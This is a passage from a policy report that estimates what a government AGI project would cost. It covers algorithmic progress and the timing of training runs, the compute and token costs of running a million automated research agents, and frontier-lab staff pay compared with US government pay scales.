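Some methods also save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The gap between the LSTM and an early transformer was about 350-fold when extrapolated to the larger runs of 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers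 and a better balance between model size and data explained 88 percent of the progress the researchers could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale.

Comparing each year's models with an LSTM would show rapid progress even if nobody had invented anything since the transformer. A government that plans to use a transformer already has that gain and would not get it again by waiting. The other improvements in the reconstruction multiply to only 2.6-fold over 11 years, or 9 percent a year. That is too pessimistic as a forecast, because it leaves out better data and post-training, and waiting might bring another invention as important as the transformer. The experiments also used tiny models, and the result for 2023 extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Despite these limits, the reconstruction is a good reason to treat threefold a year as uncertain in both directions.

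*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found mostly large-scale methods because they were scaling up. If compute stopped growing, they might look harder for methods that work at a constant size.

### When delay saves money and when it costs more

The effect of a year's delay depends on the target:

cost next year ÷ cost now = growth of the target ÷ (improvement in algorithms × improvement in compute per dollar)

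The target here is measured in effective compute, the amount of compute a project would need with today's methods. For a fixed capability, the target stays the same, so its growth factor is 1. If reaching that capability costs $500 billion today and chip prices don't change, it would cost $167 billion after a year of threefold algorithmic progress, or $83 billion after a year of sixfold progress.

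The frontier moves much faster. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses Epoch AI's rates of fivefold yearly growth in training compute and threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, which together raise the frontier's effective compute 15-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a more conservative tenfold. At the higher rate, a newcomer with the same methods as the leaders would need five times as much compute as the year before to match them, because the target would be 15 times higher and its algorithms only three times better. The better algorithms wouldn't help it catch up, since the leaders would have them too.

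The cluster's price rises less than fivefold because developers also run their chips for longer and chips get cheaper. The largest AI data centres have been growing 3.3-fold a year. If compute per dollar improves by 30 percent a year, the cost of matching them rises about 2.5-fold annually.

| Target | Now ($ billion) | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, algorithms improve 3× a year | 500 | 167 | 56 |
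| Fixed, algorithms improve 6× a year | 500 | 83 | 14 |
| Fixed, catching up at 16× a year | 500 | 31 | 2 |
| Frontier, at Leicht's cost of delay | 500 | 700 | 900 |
| Frontier, cost rises 2.5× a year | 500 | 1,250 | 3,125 |

Leicht's warning that each six months of delay adds about $100 billion applies to a project that has to match the best American model. The cost of matching it can rise even while the price of any given capability falls rapidly. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the frontier models rose three- to eighteenfold because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

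If a government wants AGI for the work it can do, the level of capability it needs is fixed. But if it wants AGI before its rivals, or wants to avoid depending on them, it has to keep up with whatever they build. At the growth rate in the last row of the table, costs would exceed most national budgets within two years, so growth would probably slow before then.

With a fixed target, waiting can even produce the model sooner. Suppose a training run would take three years on a given cluster with today's methods, and the developer cannot change the methods once it begins. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the developer could wait 13 months, train for 11 and finish a year earlier. At that rate, it never makes sense to start a run that would last longer than about 11 months. If they improve sixfold a year, the limit is about 7 months. Waiting only helps if somebody else keeps improving the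 methods while the developer waits.

### What the AGI estimates assume

Most of the estimates leave algorithms out of the dollar total.

| Estimate | What it prices | How algorithms affect the price |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | A cluster of a given size in 2030 | They don't |
| Epoch AI, 2030 run | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | They don't |
| Berg and Ho | The largest run that a budget allows | They don't |
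| Juijn and colleagues | A list of equipment and staff | They don't, though the laboratory would look for new methods |
| Abecassis and colleagues | The hardware of a leading cluster | They don't |
| Leicht | A model that matches the frontier | Only through the rising cost of delay |
| Forum claim about a "GPT-6-sized" model | A fixed amount of effective compute | They cut the compute needed about 240-fold over five years |

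A cost estimate that ignores algorithmic progress can still get the price of a cluster right, but it understates what the cluster could do. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, Epoch AI's projected 2030 training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would match one of 1.5 × 10³² FLOP using 2024 algorithms. The omission matters more when an estimate uses an older compute requirement, such as Cotra's, because ignoring later improvements could overstate the cost of AGI by a factor of hundreds.

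### What unpublished methods are worth

A project benefits only from the methods it knows about. A US project run through contracts with the leading laboratories, as the USCC recommended, could require them to share their methods. A European or multinational project would have to rely on published research, open models and the people it hired.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 to estimate how much such knowledge is worth. They compared each major developer with a group of small ones. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as the small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Microsoft's advantage probably owes a lot to its Phi models, which are small and were trained largely on text generated by other models.

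A frontier project shouldn't expect to lose or gain anything close to 60-fold. Mertens and colleagues found that training compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, and that private methods matter mostly for smaller models. Knowing the methods also doesn't guarantee an efficient model. Even within one company, compute efficiency varied about 41-fold between the most and least efficient models.

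Progress shared by all developers raised efficiency 7.5-fold over about 19 months, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. This is the most relevant rate for an outsider, and it suggests that useful methods spread quickly.

The cost to an outsider of lacking the laboratories' private methods can be estimated from how many months behind it is. If it is six months behind and methods become three times as efficient each year, it needs 1.7 times as much compute for the same result. The table applies this adjustment to all of the reference project's costs except staff.

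| Lag in methods | Total if methods improve 3× a year ($ billion) | Total if methods improve 6× a year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 230 | 230 |
| Six months | 387 | 542 |
| One year | 660 | 1,305 |

The lags are only examples, since laboratories have no reason to reveal how far ahead they are. Closing even a six-month lag would be worth more than $150 billion to the project, six times what Leicht sets aside for buying AI companies in the member countries. The most valuable methods are probably in American laboratories that aren't for sale. A project with a fixed target could save most of the extra cost by waiting six months for the methods to spread.

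### Delaying the reference project by a year

Suppose the reference project starts a year late. Compute per dollar improves by 30 percent during that year and, for simplicity, the cost of buildings and electricity for a given amount of compute falls at the same rate. The project either aims for the capability that 5 gigawatts would provide today or tries to keep its place relative to the largest private data centres.

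| Item | Start now ($ billion) | Fixed target, 3× | Fixed target, 6× | Moving frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and networking | 140 | 36 | 18 | 350 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 60 | 15 | 8 | 150 |
| Electricity | 15 | 4 | 2 | 38 |
| Staff | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 230 | 70 | 43 | 553 |

The year's delay saves at least $160 billion if the target is fixed and adds $323 billion in the other case. Even if algorithms didn't improve, cheaper computing would lower the cost of the fixed target to $180 billion. If the project only had to copy a capability another developer had already reached, and methods improved 16-fold, it would cost about $25 billion, more than half of it for staff.

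Algorithmic progress also strengthens the case for building 1 gigawatt first and deciding on the other 4 after two years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that gigawatt could by then do the work of 9 gigawatts running today's methods, so a project with a fixed target wouldn't need the other 4. At 1.8-fold a year, the low end of Ho and colleagues' 2024 range, it would need to add about half a gigawatt. A project that had to keep pace with the frontier would need far more than the original plan, because its 6 million H100-equivalents would have to grow to about 65 million over the same two years.

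## The cost of running automated researchers

Better methods make AGI cheaper, and a project could hand much of the work of finding them to automated researchers, which are AI agents that do AI research in place of people. Each agent needs accelerators for as long as it works, so the project would need computing power long after it had finished training the model. Running one million agents would cost about $32 billion a year at $20 per million tokens, though a project with its own chips could probably run them for much less.

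Most of the AGI estimates, including Aschenbrenner's, leave out the cost of running automated researchers, because they price only the cluster or training run that produces the model. Leicht's plan is a partial exception, with $3 billion for foreign AI agents in the first 18 months. A company can use customer revenue to run its models, but a government laboratory with few customers would have to budget for it. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected the chips used for inference to far outnumber those in training clusters.

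### From tokens to dollars

The basic formula is short:

cost per year = number of agents × tokens per second × seconds per year × price per token

An agent that writes 50 tokens a second without stopping produces about 1.6 billion tokens a year. At $20 per million tokens, it costs about $31,500 a year, or $3.60 an hour.

That price is slightly below the $25 listed for Claude Opus 4.6, and it covers only what the agent writes. Providers also charge for what agents read, including code, documents and their own earlier work. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which it converts to about 5 million output tokens with Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million with Kimi K2.6, a cheaper open model. That works out to about $60 per million output tokens for Opus and $12 for Kimi, apparently including the cost of reading.

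| Agents running nonstop | Yearly cost at $12 ($ billion) | At $20 ($ billion) | At $60 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 1 million | 19 | 32 | 95 |
| 100 million | 1,900 | 3,200 | 9,500 |

Faster agents cost more per token. Dean worked through an example with 1,000 specialised chips running a model of 10 trillion parameters. The chips could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The faster copies produce about a fifteenth as many tokens in total on the same hardware, so each token costs about 15 times as much.

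### What counts as one researcher

Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 a leading company could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so an agent writing 50 tokens a second does the thinking of 30 people. The workforce he predicted would therefore take about 3.3 million such agents, which would cost $105 billion a year. Counting each researcher as a separate agent would wrongly put the cost at $3.2 trillion. He also described the same workforce as 1 million copies, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person.

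Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, used a similar conversion. They divided the number of tokens that OpenAI's models could process in a day by the number a person gets through while reading, thinking and writing. They estimated about 7 million digital workers, but only for tasks that AI could already do. An agent that writes quickly may also waste much of its output on failed attempts. According to the forum post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, the number of tokens needed per unit of useful work is poorly measured.

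### What the laboratories run today

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. The formula puts their cost at $0.9 billion a year, but they may not write nonstop. Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions from that month. If these came from the same 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision at least once every 80 seconds or so on average. An agent writing 50 tokens a second would produce 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 words, in that time. The agents probably spend some of it waiting for programs and experiments to finish.

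Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* notes that Anthropic based the measurement on its own records, including Slack messages, and found no area in which Claude works without people.

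OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day that people worked.

These figures suggest that the $20 formula is too low. If the top tenth of researchers spend at least $7,000 a day and the next 40 percent at least $600, the average is at least $940 a day. Dividing that by 3.1 gives about $300 for eight hours of agent work, or $38 an hour, about ten times the formula's $3.60. One million agents at that rate would cost about $330 billion a year. The difference may arise because OpenAI's agents read a great deal, use expensive models or write faster than 50 tokens a second. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's measurements don't cover all usage and the spending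 and working-time figures may not count the same agents.

OpenAI is also far from giving each researcher hundreds of agents. The ratio of 3.1 agent-days to each human workday equals roughly one agent running around the clock for every researcher. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, even its heaviest users, at the 99th percentile, ran only a little over 60 hours of agent work a day in June. That is two or three agents running nonstop. With one million agents, each of the reference project's 3,000 staff would have to oversee about 330.

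Agents would need to become much more independent for that to work. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. Running a million agents makes more sense with that system than with the intern.

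### What an owner pays

A provider's list price has to cover its research, training runs, staff, idle chips and profit. A project that owns its cluster and model has already paid for most of these elsewhere in its budget. For an extra hour of agent work, it pays for electricity and gives up other uses of the chips.

Dean forecast that the leading company would spend $20 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2027 and use 6 percent of it to run 300,000 research agents at 230 tokens a second each. That works out to about $2.20 per million tokens, a ninth of the $20 list price. At $2.20, one million agents writing 50 tokens a second each would cost $3.5 billion a year. However, Dean assumed the company would use specialised inference chips of its own design.

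Epoch AI bases its estimates on chips that already exist. It calculated how quickly racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, and adjusted the results to match 111 real tests of the model's previous version. The speed depends heavily on how much input the model has to process. The table converts Epoch AI's world totals for late 2025 into the hardware that one million agents would need. The last column uses Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year to own and run a gigawatt.

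| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, per rack | Racks for 1 million agents | Share of the reference project's computing power | Yearly cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 417,000 | 120 | 0.4% | 0.2 |
| 25,000 | 125,000 | 400 | 1.2% | 0.5 |
| 128,000 | 10,400 | 4,800 | 14% | 6 |

The last row is the safest estimate to use for research agents, which often have to keep a large codebase in context. Even that row's $6 billion is less than a fifth of the $32 billion list-price figure. It could be too low if the project's model were much larger than Kimi, or if the agents' demand peaked at certain hours and left chips idle at others. Epoch also required a minimum speed of only 35 tokens a second for each user, and raising that to 50 would increase the cost somewhat.

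Monitoring the agents costs extra. Anthropic passes every action on its platform through an automated monitor before the agent can carry it out. Dean assumed that a monitor costing a tenth as much to run as the agents would check about half of all tokens, which adds 5 percent to their cost.

### Why hard tasks stay expensive

Token prices alone are a poor guide to the cost of a research result, because harder tasks use more tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the number of tokens AI models generate per task grew about 100,000-fold in seven years.

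In December 2025 Ord estimated what agents cost per hour of human work replaced. If an agent costs $20 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, however long the agent takes. He used a chart from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, and compared the results with a human software engineer's rate of $120 an hour.

At their most economical task length, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3). Costs rose steeply near the limit of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. On the longest tasks it could manage, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as the engineer, and failed half the time. If a buyer could recognise failures and retry with the same odds each time, the cost per success would double to $700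 an hour.

Ord warned that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, which could make them look several times too expensive. He had data for only a few models, all of them now old. His evidence is more useful for showing how costs rise near a model's limits than for estimating what 2026 agents cost.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell about threefold. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained on larger ones' answers tend to do better on tests than on other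 work.

Both findings can be right, because Epoch tracks the price of the same task over time, while Ord compares the cost of the hardest tasks each model can do. A project at the frontier would keep giving its agents harder tasks, so it would keep paying the high prices of tasks that models have only just become able to do.

### Computing power for experiments

Human and automated researchers both have to test ideas by training models, which can take far more compute than running the agents. Dean's best guess was that by the end of 2027 the leading company would spend 35 percent of its compute on research experiments, 20 percent on training runs and 6 percent on running the agents. He kept the agents' share at 6 percent because he thought the company would already have plenty of research labour and too little compute for experiments.

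The reference project would face the same shortage. Its whole cluster could complete about 7,000 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a year, which is more than two for each of its 3,000 staff but only one for every 140 of its million agents.

Aschenbrenner considered limited compute for experiments the most important obstacle to rapid automated research. He argued that a million times as much research effort could still make progress ten times faster. He thought agents could learn a lot from small experiments, since researchers trained the original transformer on only eight GPUs in a few days. Agents could also spend the equivalent of months checking an experiment before running it. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

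His friend James Bradbury made the best case he had heard against this. Tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the laboratories account for most progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributed this to academics not having enough compute. If so, adding researchers without adding chips won't help much.

Aschenbrenner answered that most academics had worked on other kinds of AI and didn't know the laboratories' unpublished methods. He also pointed to a rumour that Google DeepMind had much more compute for experiments than OpenAI but wasn't making much faster progress. His answer weakens Bradbury's example, but it doesn't establish the tenfold gain, which is based on Aschenbrenner's judgment and conversations with colleagues.

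Recent evidence is limited. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown. The company calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses, with low confidence, that AI helps Anthropic's staff as much as working about 1.55 times faster would. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track several measures of automation, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour.

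### Using one cluster for both jobs

The same accelerators can train a model and then run it, so a project doesn't necessarily need a second cluster. The reference project could use all its chips for a 100-day training run, then run agents and experiments for the other 265 days of the year. It could also keep the agents working during training. If one million agents took 14 percent of the chips, the training run would last about 117 days instead of 100.

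OpenAI's experience in August suggests that a developer can move chips between workloads quickly. When new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. About 85 percent of the freed computing power went to other models. These were all training and research workloads, so the example doesn't show a switch to running agents for long periods.

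Reading text mostly requires arithmetic, but writing depends on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, so some chips are better suited to one than the other. A cluster bought for the cheapest arithmetic may be a poor choice for agents that write a lot. Agents also don't need one large network connecting all the chips, so the project could run them on older chips or on chips in different places.

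### Adding one million agents to the reference project

The table shows what one million agents would add to the cost if they worked for all five years and the training cluster were left free for other jobs. It uses Dean's ratio of 35 units of compute for experiments to every 6 for running agents.

| Arrangement | Extra cost per year ($ billion) | Five-year project total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
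| No agents | 0 | 230 |
| Own chips, 25,000 tokens read per 1,000 written | 0.5 | 233 |
| Own chips, 128,000 tokens read per 1,000 written | 6 | 261 |
| The same, plus chips for experiments | 42 | 442 |
| List price of $20 per million tokens | 32 | 388 |
| List price of $60, including reading | 95 | 703 |

One million agents reading long documents, with Dean's share of experiments, would need almost as much computing power as the entire reference project. Running them on the project's existing cluster would leave almost nothing for training.

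It is generous to assume that the agents would work for five years, since the project would first have to train or obtain a model good enough to do the research. If they worked only for the last two years, they would add $63 billion at the $20 price, bringing the total to $293 billion.

Buying the tokens would avoid the cost of extra hardware, but prices might rise. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. It expects shortages to be worst for agents that read long documents. At the end of 2025, the Blackwell chips in its estimate could together have generated about 500 million tokens a second for such work, and one million agents would have used a tenth of that.

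## Staff at frontier-laboratory pay

People still have to direct automated researchers, and the leading laboratories pay them very well. The reference project budgets $1 million a year for each of its 3,000 staff, or $15 billion over five years. Anthropic's average per employee is already about $1.3 million a year, and it could approach $3 million once the company's accounts include all the shares it has promised. Even at $3 million per person, staff would cost the project much less than its hardware.

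### What the laboratories pay

The best figures come from Anthropic, which had to disclose its costs before selling shares to the public. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that the company spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, when it had about 5,300 employees. That is equivalent to $1.29 million per employee per year. About $1.1 billion of the quarterly total was stock. The rest, which includes benefits and payroll taxes, comes to about $460,000 per employee per year. These averages cover all employees, including those in sales and operations.

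They also leave out a large part of what Anthropic has promised its staff. Many employees hold restricted stock that depends on the company going public, and none of its cost had appeared in the accounts by the end of June, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* later estimated that Anthropic will record $8.2 billion on the day of the share sale and another $24.1 billion over about two years. The second amount alone is about $2.3 million a year for each current employee, or roughly $2.7 million with the $460,000 added.

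OpenAI's figures are less certain. Its stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). Jacobs notes in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that the number comes from data OpenAI gave investors, and that the company declined to comment on it. The number excludes salaries. OpenAI expected its total stock compensation to rise by about $3 billion a year through 2030, which would take it from $6 billion to around $21 billion, though some of the increase would go to new employees.

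Published salaries are much lower than these averages because they leave out stock. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion* gives salary ranges from companies' H-1B visa filings for foreign workers. The filings cover only a few people at each company, including Thinking Machines Lab. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee* gives the salary OpenAI advertised for one senior post.

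| Employer and type of pay | Amount | People covered | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all personnel costs | $1.3 million a year | Average of about 5,300 | Company filing |
| OpenAI, stock only | $1.5 million in 2025 | Average of about 4,000 | Press report on investor data |
| OpenAI, salary | $200,000–530,000 | 29 technical staff | Visa filings |
| Anthropic, salary | $300,000–690,000 | 14 staff | Visa filings |
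| Thinking Machines Lab, salary | $450,000–500,000 | 4 technical staff | Visa filings |
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | $555,000 plus stock | One post | Job advertisement |
| Meta, largest offers | Hundreds of millions of dollars, rarely up to $1 billion | A few senior researchers and executives | Press reports |

Meta's offers are outliers and a poor basis for a budget. The figures come from press reports, and the often-quoted signing bonuses of up to $100 million are a claim by Sam Altman, the head of Meta's rival OpenAI. Meta did hire more than 20 people from OpenAI, which responded with retention bonuses, some worth millions. Paying 20 people $100 million each would cost the reference project $2 billion, less than 1 percent of its budget.

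### What the US government can pay

The General Schedule, the main pay scale for US civil servants, is capped at about $197,000 in 2026. Agencies can exceed that limit in several ways, but none comes close to average pay at the laboratories. "Critical position pay" raises the limit to about $250,000 for up to 800 posts across the government, and higher pay requires the president's approval. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, can hire scientists outside the normal rules, but their total pay cannot exceed the vice president's official salary of a little under $300,000. The Tech Force, a federal programme launched in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 technologists, offers roughly $150,000 to $200,000.

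The national laboratories have more freedom to set pay. Universities and companies run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories under contract, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, and the employees of those 16 are not civil servants. But federal law limits how much the government will reimburse a contractor for any one employee's pay, and in 2025 the limit was $671,000. The contractor can pay more if it finds the money elsewhere, and the head of an agency can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers.

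A contractor-run laboratory could therefore match most of the salaries in the table, but it could not offer stock. To match Anthropic's full average pay, it would need an exception for most of its researchers, which would be hard to call narrow. The limit doesn't apply when the government buys a commercial service at a fixed price, because the supplier then decides what to pay its staff.

### How the estimates treat staff

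Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI's projections to 2030 leave out staff because they price only a computing cluster. Berg and Ho set aside a fifth of their budget, or $146 billion, for everything other than hardware, but don't say how much of that is pay.

Juijn and colleagues budget for 3,000 people at an average of €500,000, which makes staff 14 percent of their European plan. By comparison, Anthropic employed 43 people in Britain in 2024 at an average cost of almost £560,000 (about €660,000 at the time), according to its British accounts as reported in City AM's *Anthropic*. Shares made up 40 percent of that cost. The European budget would have covered the cash part but less than half of the shares.

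Pay has risen since then. Teknofilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado* converts Anthropic's average spending per employee in 2026 to about €95,700 a month, or €1.15 million a year. At that rate, staff would cost the European laboratory €10.3 billion instead of €4.5 billion, and the whole plan would cost about €37 billion.

Cottier and colleagues estimated the staff share of development costs for four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Researchers, engineers and their managers made up 29 to 49 percent with equity included, and 19 to 33 percent without it. For these rough estimates, they took the list of contributors to each model, assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their working time on it, and used a median cost of $330,000 a year per person. The 49 percent is for Gemini Ultra, which they considered unusual because Google's own chips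 are cheap and the model had 941 listed contributors. They warned against applying the range to future models.

Personnel accounts for a much smaller share of costs in Anthropic's recent accounts. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, which implies costs of about $17 billion. Personnel made up 19 percent of that. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Personnel fell to just under 10 percent of costs that quarter, partly because Anthropic had bought so much extra computing.

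But these costs include running Claude for customers, which Cottier and colleagues left out. If half of Anthropic's other spending in the third quarter went on research, personnel would be about 18 percent of development costs. That split is similar to Epoch AI's estimate for how OpenAI divided its compute in 2025. Adding restricted stock at $3 billion a quarter would raise the personnel share to 37 percent, within the range that Cottier and colleagues found. Both percentages are somewhat too high because they count every employee as a developer. Still, the apparent fall in the staff share seems to come largely from stock that hasn't yet been recorded in the accounts.

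Staff's share of Anthropic's spending could fall in the coming year as spending on computing grows. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 under purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is about ten times its current annual spending on personnel.

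### The reference project at $1 million and $3 million a head

Raising average pay from $1 million to $3 million would cost the reference project $6 billion more a year, or $30 billion over five years.

| Average cost per person | Staff, per year ($ billion) | Staff, five years ($ billion) | Project total ($ billion) | Staff share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000, roughly the top of the federal scale | 0.6 | 3 | 218 | 1% |
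| $1 million | 3 | 15 | 230 | 7% |
| $1.3 million, Anthropic's current average | 3.9 | 20 | 235 | 8% |
| $3 million | 9 | 45 | 260 | 17% |

The number of staff is as uncertain as their pay. The project would have about 2,000 H100-equivalents per employee, whereas OpenAI had around 435 at the end of 2025. At OpenAI's ratio, the project would need about 14,000 people. At $1 million each per year, they would cost $70 billion over five years, bringing the project's total to $285 billion. The number of staff could be lower, because a government laboratory would need fewer people in sales and customer support, and AI agents could do some of the work. According to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the list-price value of Anthropic staff's own use of Claude has exceeded the company's monthly personnel costs, excluding stock, since April 2026.

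Paying federal salaries instead of $1 million salaries would save $12 billion over five years. However, the hardware costs $28 billion a year, so if lower pay slowed recruitment enough to leave it idle for just over five months, the delay would cancel out the saving.

Better staff can also get more out of the same machines. Paying $3 million salaries adds $30 billion, about 14 percent of what the project spends on hardware, buildings and electricity. A team that raised utilization from 35 to 40 percent would provide about 14 percent more computing, enough to offset the added salaries. Recruits who closed a six-month lag in training methods would be worth over $150 billion.

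These comparisons assume that higher pay attracts people who can make such improvements. That is plausible, but the size of an offer is weak evidence for it, because Meta's packages show only what one company was willing to pay. A few experienced people could also matter more than the staff average. Hiring more beginners for the same total cost cannot make up for a shortage of people who have run a very large training job.

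### Could a state pay less?

Some researchers would accept lower pay for work they consider important. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 and still hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's staff also care about more than money. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* describes a class of voting shares that employees will receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

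But the British institute is far smaller than the reference project, and a mission that attracts dozens of people may not attract 3,000. Even a company with a strong sense of mission can't rely on that alone to attract staff. Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up AI research for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate admitted he had said he wouldn't be happy, because he wanted to do good and build a lasting business. The Manhattan Project recruited scientists from universities, but they had no million-dollar stock awards to give up.

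A state could also attract staff by offering more computing power. Juijn and colleagues argue that academics have moved to companies mainly to test their ideas at a larger scale. The reference project would have more computing power per employee than OpenAI, which might persuade some people to accept less money. A project with late or outdated chips would lose this advantage and probably have to pay more.

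Secrecy could raise or lower pay. If the government classified the project's methods, staff couldn't legally take them to a company, so companies might offer them lower salaries. But researchers might ask for more money before joining, because they couldn't publish or use the same methods in their next job. Secrecy would also shrink the pool of recruits. Only US citizens can normally hold a security clearance, so the foreign researchers in the visa filings couldn't do classified work at any salary.

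Contracting with an existing laboratory, as the USCC recommended, would avoid most of the hiring problem. The team would stay together and keep its stock, and the government wouldn't have to put anyone on a federal pay scale. But the company would include its pay costs, and probably a profit, in the price. If the contract barred the company from selling its models commercially, the stock could lose much of its value and employees would want compensation.

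Stock awards could cost more than salaries. Anthropic still has $24.1 billion of stock compensation to charge over about two years, which is more than the reference project's five-year staff budget at $1 million a head. Leicht's plan allows for this kind of cost, with a staff budget that works out at more than $5 million per person per year. The government could also secure a company's staff by buying part of the company. OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake with the Trump administration in June 2026, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. Neither side had disclosed terms, and the talks don't show that the government would get the company's research more cheaply.

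Background investigations would cost little by comparison. The US government charges its agencies roughly $6,000 for a top-secret investigation, so vetting 3,000 people would cost about $18 million. But a top-secret clearance took around eight months in early 2025, and paying all 3,000 people $1 million a year while they waited would cost $2 billion. The project could avoid this by giving them unclassified work or hiring people who already had clearances.
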